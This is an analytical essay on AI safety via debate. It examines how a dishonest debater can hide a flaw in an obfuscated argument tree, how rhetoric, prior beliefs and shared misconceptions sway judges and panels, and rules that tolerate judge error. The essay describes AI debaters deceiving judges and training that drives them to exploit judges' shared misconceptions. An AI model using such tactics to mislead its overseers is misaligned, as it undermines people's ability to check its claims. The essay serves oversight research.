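Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself). RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater says that it does have prime factors, because a standard test shows that the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

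- RSA-2048 has no prime factors.
  - It has no prime factor smaller than X.
  - It has no prime factor larger than X.

Both debaters know that at least one of the sub-claims is false, but they have no known feasible way to always tell which one. If they did, they could keep dividing the range until only a factor was left, and no known method can factor RSA-2048 in a feasible amount of time.

In the variant in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the dishonest debater cuts the range into many intervals and claims that each one contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, so with 1,024 intervals, an honest debater who picks a claim at random has at most a 0.2% chance of picking a false one. The obstacle is finding the factors, which the judge could check with one multiplication if somebody produced them.

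Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that factors are much harder to find than errors in the proof about the test, so failing to find a factor means very little. They also give a more general method for spreading one flaw over as many steps as the dishonest debater likes.

Let F be a false claim, and let A, B and C be claims that are each about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater knows. The dishonest debater argues:

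- F
  - A
    - If B, then A.
    - If (if B, then A), then A.
  - If A, then F.
    - If C, then (if A, then F).
    - If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F).

As in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Exactly one of the four leaves is then false, whichever of A, B and C are true. If A is true, "If A, then F" is false, and which of the two leaves below it is false depends on whether C is true. If A is false, the false leaf is one of the two below A, and which one depends on whether B is true. Anyone who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true must give each leaf a 25% chance of being false.

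Splitting each claim in two for ten rounds produces 1,024 leaves, of which exactly one is false. The honest debater can say only that each leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true. If the debate ends on a random leaf, a perfect judge will find for the dishonest debater 1,023 times out of 1,024. Even a judge who checked 100 leaves would have only about a 10% chance of finding the false one. A researcher who tested the judge on the leaves from such debates would measure a leaf error rate of zero, even though the dishonest debater won nearly every debate.

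These nested conditionals would look suspicious in an ordinary debate, but Barnes and Christiano describe a less conspicuous version in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. It should probably be true if the dishonest answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends both of these claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has built up enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

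Barnes and Christiano believe they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But they built the trees themselves and, according to a reply in the discussion of their report, hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some of the arguments may be easier to refute than they seemed.

A judge who rejects every long argument that neither debater can fully check will reject some true conclusions, because many honest arguments are also long and would fail if any one of many steps were wrong. Accepting all such arguments would mean accepting some false conclusions, because obfuscated arguments are hard to tell from honest ones. In both cases, one debater says that a flaw is too unlikely to worry about and the other says that there is probably one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every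 step in the obfuscated one.

### How many flaws does it take?

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument is safe to trust only if it is short enough that random checking would probably find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. The example of the published papers that Li and colleagues use quantifies this difference.

Suppose Alice's claim counts as correct if most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If fewer than 50 actually do, she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching a false claim by checking one paper from her list at random. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her, a single false claim is enough to make her conclusion wrong. Bob's chance of catching it with one check could then be as low as 1 in 50, and he would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it.

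These chances multiply as the tree gets deeper. If every claim is split in the same way for three levels, a random path has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false leaf when Alice claims two-thirds, but the chance may be as low as 1 in 125,000 when she claims a bare majority. Li and colleagues prove that cleverer rules can't avoid this if they treat human judgment as a black box. The number of questions someone must ask the human oracle, or predict the answers to, grows at the same rate as the number of random checks.

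Two protocols, prover-estimator debate and a newer one by Li and colleagues, therefore restrict debaters to arguments that don't depend so delicately on single claims. This deals with obfuscation when such an argument exists, but it doesn't help when the only available support for a true conclusion is a long chain of steps that must all be correct.

### Setting a bound without an answer key

Irving's post proposes a similar kind of robustness to the judge's own errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though no one knows which ones, and has the debate favour only arguments that would still hold if people made that many errors. Developers need a value for ε to use such a rule.

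In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked where that value would come from. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. But many of the questions people would have to answer in a debate have no known right answers to check theirs against, so Dai didn't see how an experiment could verify ε.

Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive errors on this scale. In Dai's analogy, Alice and Bob debate about one computer program, using an oracle that determines whether any given program will eventually stop. Bob may reject the oracle's answers on a fraction ε of all programs. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny part of the total, so Bob can reject all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle.

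The same could happen with human judgment. If a debate depends on 10,000 claims, out of a billion that are equally common in the natural distribution, those claims make up only 0.001% of the distribution. With ε set at 0.1%, Bob could dispute every one of them. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it. How much the problem matters depends on which distribution ε refers to. If ε were a fraction of the questions that come up in this debate, Bob couldn't dispute them all.

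One of the two ways Irving suggested to measure ε is to put more resources into some of the questions, for example by giving them to a team with more expertise and more time, and to see how often the team's answers differ from the ordinary judge's. This works in some cases, but only if developers know which distribution to draw the questions from, which he concedes is hard to know.

Even with a perfect answer key, a judge would have to answer about 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. The team would also have to be far more accurate than the judge, because a team wrong on 1% of questions can't certify an error rate of 0.1%. Like any expert answer key, the team's answers also won't reveal mistakes that the team shares with the judge.

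More resources don't always correct shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have confirmed an ordinary physicist's error. In another comment, Irving mentions that people like to be optimistic about new AI safety schemes. Such a bias could lead to the wrong answer even if people judged every branch of the argument and the debaters had no chance to choose between leaves.

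In Irving's other approach, developers would pick a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful results, and then lower it a little. He says this option "isn't amazing" but expects to need the same method for other safety settings that make a system less capable.

This procedure finds the largest error rate the work can tolerate, not the rate at which people actually err. If people are wrong on 5% of the relevant questions and the work becomes impossible once ε exceeds 1%, developers will set ε slightly below 1%. The debates will run smoothly, but the guarantee won't apply to them. Developers also have to recognise when research is making progress, which is one of the judgments Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get systematically wrong in AI safety. A setting that lets through convincing but false results could look more productive than one that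 blocks them.

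## How presentation and prior belief shift a judge's verdict

Debaters choose how to argue for a claim as well as which claim to bring to the judge. Judges may lean towards one answer before reading anything. Either the presentation or the prior belief can make a judge misjudge a claim they would otherwise have got right. Most experiments on these effects used whole debates or whole answers, so their results don't transfer directly to the single claim a debate comes down to.

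### Who took the necklace?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, examines whether debaters can win judges over through style. It uses four detective stories. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One debater accuses Fiona Duncan, who took it, and points to heel marks in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

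Language models wrote the debates. Each debater spoke three times, first setting out facts of the case, then accusing a suspect, and finally rebutting the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but couldn't invent any. The judges never saw the original story. To make the task hard, the researchers had the dishonest debater accuse the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had found most suspicious.

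Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one debater used one of four styles in its accusation and rebuttal. The 16 versions covered two variants of each style for each side, making 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for being right.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater, in percentage points | 95% interval |
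|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Wrote at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Organised its argument around the facts in the opening speeches | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or professional-sounding terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of argument, such as a straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four pooled | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

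Judges chose the manipulated side 58.6% of the time. If they had ignored style, they would have chosen it about half the time, because the researchers manipulated each side equally often. The shift is statistically significant when all the styles are pooled, but not for any single style. The study was too small to show whether one style works better than another.

Judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in plain debates, 66.9% when the first speaker used one of the styles, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. On these figures, the styles helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so this pattern may be due to chance.

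### How far to trust the 8.6 points

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. Otherwise they generated another. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate what an average wordy or jargon-filled argument would do. But a trained debater would also select its arguments, using the verdicts of the judge it faces, so it might shift verdicts more.

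The manipulated side also had an easier time than it would in a real debate. The researchers rewrote only that side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a straw man or explain the jargon. If training rewarded these styles, one would expect both debaters to use them, but the researchers never tested that case.

Judges were right in only about 52% of debates, with or without manipulation, and people that unsure of the answer are easy to sway. In the study's statistical model, a style multiplies the odds that a judge chooses the side it favours by about 1.44. If the same factor applied to better judges, a manipulation favouring the wrong side would lower accuracy from 90% to about 86%, or from 99% to 98.6%. Nobody has checked whether the factor holds for them. If it does, rhetoric reduces accuracy most on claims that the judge already finds hard.

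Judges were also right more often when the honest debater spoke first (63%) than second (41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the honest debater always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain the gap just as well.

After the verdict, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed biased arguing. In manipulated debates 55% said yes, compared with 49% in plain ones. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more likely to have found the culprit. Some of them may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

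Among judges who gave reasons, 77% of those who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of the rest. In the necklace story the figures were 85% and 25%, because many of the others had settled on the colonel's pockets. But in the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, and in the two hardest stories hardly anyone cited any.

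### Twenty minutes of research

Judges may also favour an answer because a capable AI system gave it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *FindTheFlaws*, studied this by asking 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

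The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, including the 12 wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But a judge who weighs evidence correctly should on average become less confident in wrong answers. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for one wrong answer in five and never for a right one. A judge who starts out 75% confident in an answer should move up to 79% after finding nothing and drop to zero after finding a contradiction. Across the wrong answers, the judge's average confidence should therefore fall from 75% to 63%.

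The freelancers' explanations suggest what went wrong. One who accepted a wrong medical answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding nothing is only weak evidence for an answer if the searcher didn't know what to look for. Half of the freelancers had a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but they did no better than the rest (73% correct against 74%). Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to help.

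Recchia and colleagues' explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Another possible explanation is that the sources misled non-experts regardless of what they believed beforehand. One could separate the two explanations by comparing the freelancers with people who researched the same 12 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Ten people did work without AI and scored 73% overall, but their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

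A preliminary experiment tested whether hearing both sides helps. Each of its 192 participants discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of them correctly when asked directly.

- GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time.
- People who simply talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had accepted all its answers.
- People who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which isn't significantly different from 75%.

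The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but the result fits the idea behind debate. They also caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or a fuller debate.

### Opinions that judges bring with them

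The freelancers had no strong views about Lojban, but judges do have opinions on other subjects. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge single factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. This task is closer to leaf judging than the detective stories were, although the judges also read three rounds of argument and could ask questions.

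Judges gave a verdict on the claim alone, then another after hearing either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong verdict about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics and mainstream judges were about equally accurate after a debate (69.0% and 71.1%).

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, judges changed their verdict about 60% of the time when an adviser disagreed with them. This suggests that they gave way rather easily, although Rahman and colleagues write that they often resisted. An adviser who was right persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, but an adviser who was wrong also persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. An opponent made such errors less common. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions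 with a single adviser.

Debate changed the minds of only 33.3% of judges who had started out wrong with high confidence, compared with 61.5% of those who had started out wrong with low confidence. Debaters who know a judge's opinions could therefore steer the debate towards claims the judge is confidently wrong about.

### Would a single claim be safer?

A judge who sees only a leaf claim has less rhetoric to resist, because a single sentence can't be very verbose and a debater can't organise it around an earlier speech that the judge hasn't read. A judge also can't favour an answer if, unlike the freelancers in *Confirmation Bias*, they don't know which answer the claim supports or which one the AI system gave.

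Some research on AI explanations supports the case for brevity. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations led people to rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people who saw an explanation got 17.2% of the questions right, fewer than people who saw only the answer.

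But a short claim can still trigger a false belief, and it gives the judge little to correct it with. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment first ruled on a bare claim, and the debate then made them more accurate. Belief bias also misled students in arguments only three sentences long. In the necklace story, "the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pocket" is short, plainly worded and presumably true, but a judge needs to hear about the carpet to decide whether it makes him the likely thief.

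A single sentence can also contain jargon. A debater can write "the indentations are forensically inconclusive" instead of "the marks could be anyone's."

Some evidence also favours longer explanations. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), they helped people detect a system's errors when reading, but made people worse at detecting them when listening. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations made no difference to people's confidence, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale with or without them. The effect of length evidently depends on what the extra words contain and whether people read or hear them.

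Attaching a source to the claim a debate comes down to should help correct judges' false beliefs, but it may also make judges overconfident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who checked claims against retrieved passages were more confident in both their right and wrong verdicts than people who read a model's explanation.

All of these experiments varied what accompanied an answer or a claim, but none compared a leaf claim on its own with the same claim at the end of its debate. Whether isolating the claim helps the judge therefore remains open. I would guess that it helps with claims the judge can look up and hurts with claims about what some evidence shows, because the omitted evidence is most likely to matter for those.

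### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could take several hundred leaf claims, half of them true, from debates between trained debaters and have experts establish the answers. Different people would then judge each claim in one of four formats:

- the claim alone, with its terms defined;
- the claim with a source passage;
- the claim with the path of claims that leads down to it;
- the whole debate.

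In each format, a debater would use a persuasive style to support the true verdict, use it to support the false verdict, or not use it. The style has to fit the format, so in the shortest one only the wording of the claim would change. In formats that include a reply, the opponent would write it after seeing the manipulated text, unlike in the Brown study. The researchers would vary the speaking order within every claim and keep all the manipulated texts, not just those that sway an AI judge.

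Judges would state their opinion on the topic a week before judging, so that the researchers could compare those who lean towards the truth with those who lean away from it. The researchers would tell half of the judges which verdict the AI system favours. This would show whether hiding that information protects judges, and whether it does so equally in every format.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the Brown study, which had 297 manipulated judgments. If the full debate again produced a shift of 8.6 points, researchers would need about 2,100 manipulated judgments per format to have an 80% chance of detecting that the bare claim halves the shift. A hundred freelancers judging 48 claims each would supply 4,800 judgments, but the real requirement would be somewhat higher because judgments from the same person aren't independent.

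The main result would be the rates of false acceptance and false rejection in each format, reported separately for judges who initially leaned towards the truth and those who leaned away from it. The size of the rhetorical shift isn't enough, because a format can be harder to manipulate and still lead to more wrong verdicts. This would happen if showing only the bare claim cut the shift from 8 points to 4 but left 10% more judges stuck with a wrong first impression.

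## Whether several judges are better than one

A debate comes down to a single leaf claim, so developers can have that claim judged thoroughly. Having five people judge it takes only five judgments, however large the argument tree is. Developers could also hire experts, or give the judges a day instead of ten minutes. How much these measures help depends on why people get the claim wrong.

### Five votes

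Suppose one person in ten would misjudge a claim, and five people judge it without talking to each other. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five judges each have a 10% chance of error, and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 0.9%. But if 60% of people would misjudge the claim, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time, so the panel does worse than a single judge.

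| People who would misjudge the claim | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Under 0.0001% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. The same majority is almost certainly wrong if each voter is more likely to be wrong.

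A judge's average error rate therefore doesn't show how much a panel would help. For example, if 2% of people misjudge each of 900 claims and 82% misjudge each of another 100, a single judge gets 10% of the 1,000 claims wrong on average. A majority vote of five judges gets almost none of the 900 wrong but 96% of the other 100, so the overall error rate is still 9.6%.

A panel can use a stricter rule than a simple majority. The lawyers in *FindTheFlaws* accepted 18.4% of flawed sentences and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. If five such lawyers made independent mistakes, a majority vote would accept 4.6% of flawed sentences and reject 0.04% of correct ones. If two objections were enough to reject a sentence, the panel would accept 0.5% of flawed sentences and reject 1.2% of correct ones. Real lawyers share some mistakes, so they would do worse. A strict rule also worked best in Ought's film-review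 experiment.

### The mistakes that survive a vote

Some of the judges' errors that Michael and colleagues recorded look random. A judge who overlooks a clear argument may be the only one on a panel to do so. But a dishonest debater who plays on a false intuition may fool most of the panel, because people tend to have the same intuitions. Students in the 1983 belief-bias experiment accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If all of these arguments were equally convincing, a majority vote of five students would accept 85% of them.

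Style can have the same effect. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, 62% of the judges who explained a verdict on a manipulated debate had sided with the manipulator. If five judges were each that likely to side with the manipulator and voted independently, the majority would do so about 71% of the time.

To win before a panel of five judges that decides by majority, a dishonest debater has to fool at least three of them, so training shifts its claims towards misconceptions that the judges share. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which used AI judges, describes exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training unless the debaters are restricted in some way.

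A panel therefore protects less against a skilled opponent than we would expect from the arithmetic. It corrects slips but not the misconceptions that a debater can learn to exploit. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited attention, biased judgement and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision. Adding judges with the same background mainly makes up for limited attention.

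Judges with different backgrounds may help more. Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the proposal starts from the finding that systematic judge errors can let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce this risk, but that a majority vote will preserve any bias most jurors share. They also stress that a jury must cope with the worst claims debaters can reach, not just average ones. They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse jurors should be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether AI systems should join them.

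In the earlier example of servers patched without changing the version number, suppose 80% of the application engineers would misjudge a claim about such a server, but only 10% of the servers' maintainers would. A jury of five application engineers gets the claim wrong 94% of the time. With two application engineers and three maintainers, this drops to 18%. But whoever picks the jury has to know that maintainers are less likely to have this misconception, and a debater may find misconceptions that nobody thought of when choosing the jurors.

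### How many independent votes?

Researchers have measured shared mistakes most precisely in AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each of 1,000 sentence pairs.

If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

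*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

A panel is worth as many independent votes as it has judges when the correlation between them (φ) is 0, and only one vote when φ is 1. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

The majority vote of nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation that kept each model's actual error rates but made the errors independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some pairs were hard for all the models, but this explained only a small part of the gap between the actual and simulated majorities. Weighting the models by accuracy and combining their votes in other ways closed at most 11% of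 that gap, even when the methods could use the correct answers. On two similar collections of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

*SLMJury (2026)* found much the same with small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, and the best single model scored 89.55%. A jury whose members make different mistakes might do better, but choosing one would require knowing in advance which questions each model gets wrong.

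These figures can't be applied to human panels, because people may share fewer mistakes than models trained on similar text. Also, Kohli's answer key is a human majority vote, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be shared readings of an ambiguous sentence. The formula still applies to people. In the example with 900 easy claims and 100 misleading ones, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.64, so five people are worth 1.4 independent votes.

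### Three people and a supersonic aircraft

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people, using 507 participants recruited online and Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each debate was about one true statement and one false one. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the country had funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

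Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose one of the two specific statements, read three rounds of debate, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate and wasn't allowed to look anything up.

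Among the 92 people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. A comparison group of 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which had to defend one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Another 89 people answered a question about a different part of the same topic after the debate. Their accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be due to chance.

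The debate group's improvement is statistically significant. But that group started ten points below the adviser group and finished nine points above it, and with so few people, that final gap could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues tested voting without running a separate experiment. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, either in this experiment or in two others that continued with a group discussion. They then counted the verdicts each person had given before any discussion. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% afterwards.

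Most of that rise comes from the debate. Across the three experiments, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate, so voting added roughly four points and weighting another three. Independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach 63% in groups of three, close to the actual result. With only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

The averages don't show the large difference between groups. The table compares verdicts after the debate and pools the figures for individuals from the three experiments.

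| General belief before the debate | Individuals right | Majority of three right | Weighted vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (for groups, most members) | 70% | 83% | 86% |
| Mistaken (for groups, most members) | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Voting helped a lot when most of the group started with a correct belief, but not at all when most started with a mistaken one. There were only 36 groups of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits the idea that voting removes errors made by a few judges and keeps those most of them share. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help the groups that started out mostly mistaken, even though confident judges were right more often overall.

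A trained debater would probably make the results worse by steering towards claims on which most people are mistaken. These debaters couldn't do that because they had to defend assigned statements. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, and the judges read the whole debate rather than a single leaf claim.

### Talking before voting

Discussion might let one judge correct another. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of small-group discussion improved the groups' combined answers. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, two to four people discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes, and a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before to 62.2% after, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion can therefore make people more confident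 without making them more accurate, which is a problem for any rule that weights votes by confidence.

Other participants discussed the debate with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that wasn't statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues also ran all-AI panels, and in some of them judges gave in to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, a judge who disagreed with the other two switched sides 54% of the time, while judges in the majority switched 5% of the time. In panels of seven copies that didn't have to agree, outvoted judges gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. It isn't clear whether the variety of models made the difference,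 because the researchers had instructed the judges what to believe at the start and the mixed panels also had different personas. There is also no evidence that people on a jury would behave the same way.

### When the evidence shares a weakness

Suppose a company runs ten experiments to check whether its new AI system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. All ten suggest that it isn't, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten will be misleading only once in ten billion cases. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how such a system would behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, they could all be misleading 10% of the time.

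A panel could judge each experiment correctly and still leave the company far too confident, because the decomposition step wrongly treats the ten results as independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight schemes, including debate, may fail on safety assessments because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. They expect research by AI agents to be more correlated than research by people, because the agents share weights, training processes and data. The people reviewing that research also share biases.

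The honest debater could attack the decomposition step by naming the shared assumption. The judges would then have to estimate how likely the assumption is to fail and how many of the experiments would fail with it. They have no agreed procedure for doing this, as they do for checking an AND gate, and several judges may make the same wrong estimate for the same reason.

### Experts with more time

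Nobody in these debate experiments gave a single leaf claim to a panel of experts with hours to discuss it. The nearest evidence comes from people who worked on other tasks, mostly alone. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* and the freelancers in *Confirmation Bias* were misled by GPT-4's wrong answers even though they had time for research, but the undergraduates judged short proofs much more accurately after rereading them.

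The students could find the errors in the text in front of them. When that is possible, a panel should discuss the claim before it votes, because one person who finds the error can show it to the others. For example, the olympiad step about the solutions of an equation fails when *k* = 2. Suppose each of five judges has a 30% chance of trying that case, and that anyone who doesn't try it accepts the claim. If they vote separately, a majority will reject the claim only 16% of the time. But there is an 83% chance that at least one of them finds the counterexample, and the others can check it in seconds.

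If nobody can prove the answer, as with the experiments that share an assumption, discussion may only spread the most confident person's view. Judges should then record their verdicts and reasons before they talk. A developer can treat any disagreement in these records as a warning that the claim isn't yet simple enough to judge.

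## Debate rules that tolerate some wrong judgments

Adding judges doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, but the rules of a debate can sometimes let the right side win anyway. Researchers proposed four sets of rules with this aim in 2025 and 2026, though none of the proposals includes an experiment.

A person may misjudge a leaf claim, for instance by calling a flawed study sound. A debater who has to estimate how likely a sub-claim is may also make an error, such as saying 90% when the right figure is 95%. Rules that tolerate small errors in a debater's estimates can still fail when a person misjudges a leaf claim.

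### Letting the challenger overrule people

Irving's 2025 post on systematic human errors, written at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes the most direct remedy. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each comes up. Whenever the debate depends on a question in that set, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

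Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions, Alice's claim holds if most of 21 papers are sound, and people would judge 18 of them sound. If ε is 0.5%, Bob can overrule five of people's answers. That leaves 13 papers counted as sound, so Alice still wins. She loses if ε is 1%, because Bob can then overrule ten answers and leave only eight. An argument that needs all of its leaf claims fails if Bob overrules the answer to any one of them.

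The rule protects an honest Bob when people would accept some of Alice's false claims. He can put those questions in his set and correct the answers, if he knows which questions they are and they fit within ε.

An honest Alice gets no such help with false rejection, because only Bob can change answers. She needs enough evidence to win despite both people's mistakes and Bob's changes. If the mistakes and the changes can each affect a fraction ε of the questions, her argument is certain to win only if it can withstand errors on a fraction 2ε. In the example, suppose all 21 papers are sound and ε is 0.5%. People might wrongly reject five and Bob might overrule another five, which leaves 11, just enough for a majority.

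Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors on a fraction ε of the questions. But Bob can't write down his set of questions, since he would have to decide whether each possible question belongs in it.

The post's method therefore uses a reset copy, as in cross-examination. Once Bob has seen the main question, the developers save a copy of him, called Cliff. They can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, and they reset him after every answer. To check that he stays within his limit, they draw questions at random and count his rejections. With ε at 0.5%, he should reject no more than about 500 of 100,000. This check takes no human time, because Cliff only says which questions he rejects. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects. Because the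 developers save Cliff before the debate, Alice and Bob both know which questions he will reject.

Irving names several gaps in the rule. It doesn't specify whether ε refers to the natural or the induced distribution. Also, when computing power is limited, Bob can reject only sets of questions that have an efficient description. Questions about patched servers form such a set, but misjudged questions with nothing obvious in common may not.

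Cliff also has a great deal to work out before the debate starts, because he must decide which human answers to reject without knowing which sub-claims Alice will use. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how. Different branches may depend on the same question, so Cliff can't simply divide his allowance among them.

### Estimating the odds of each sub-claim

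Prover-estimator debate tackles a different problem, obfuscated arguments. It lets Bob express doubt about an argument without having to locate its flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the moves:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
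4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach a leaf claim, which a person judges.

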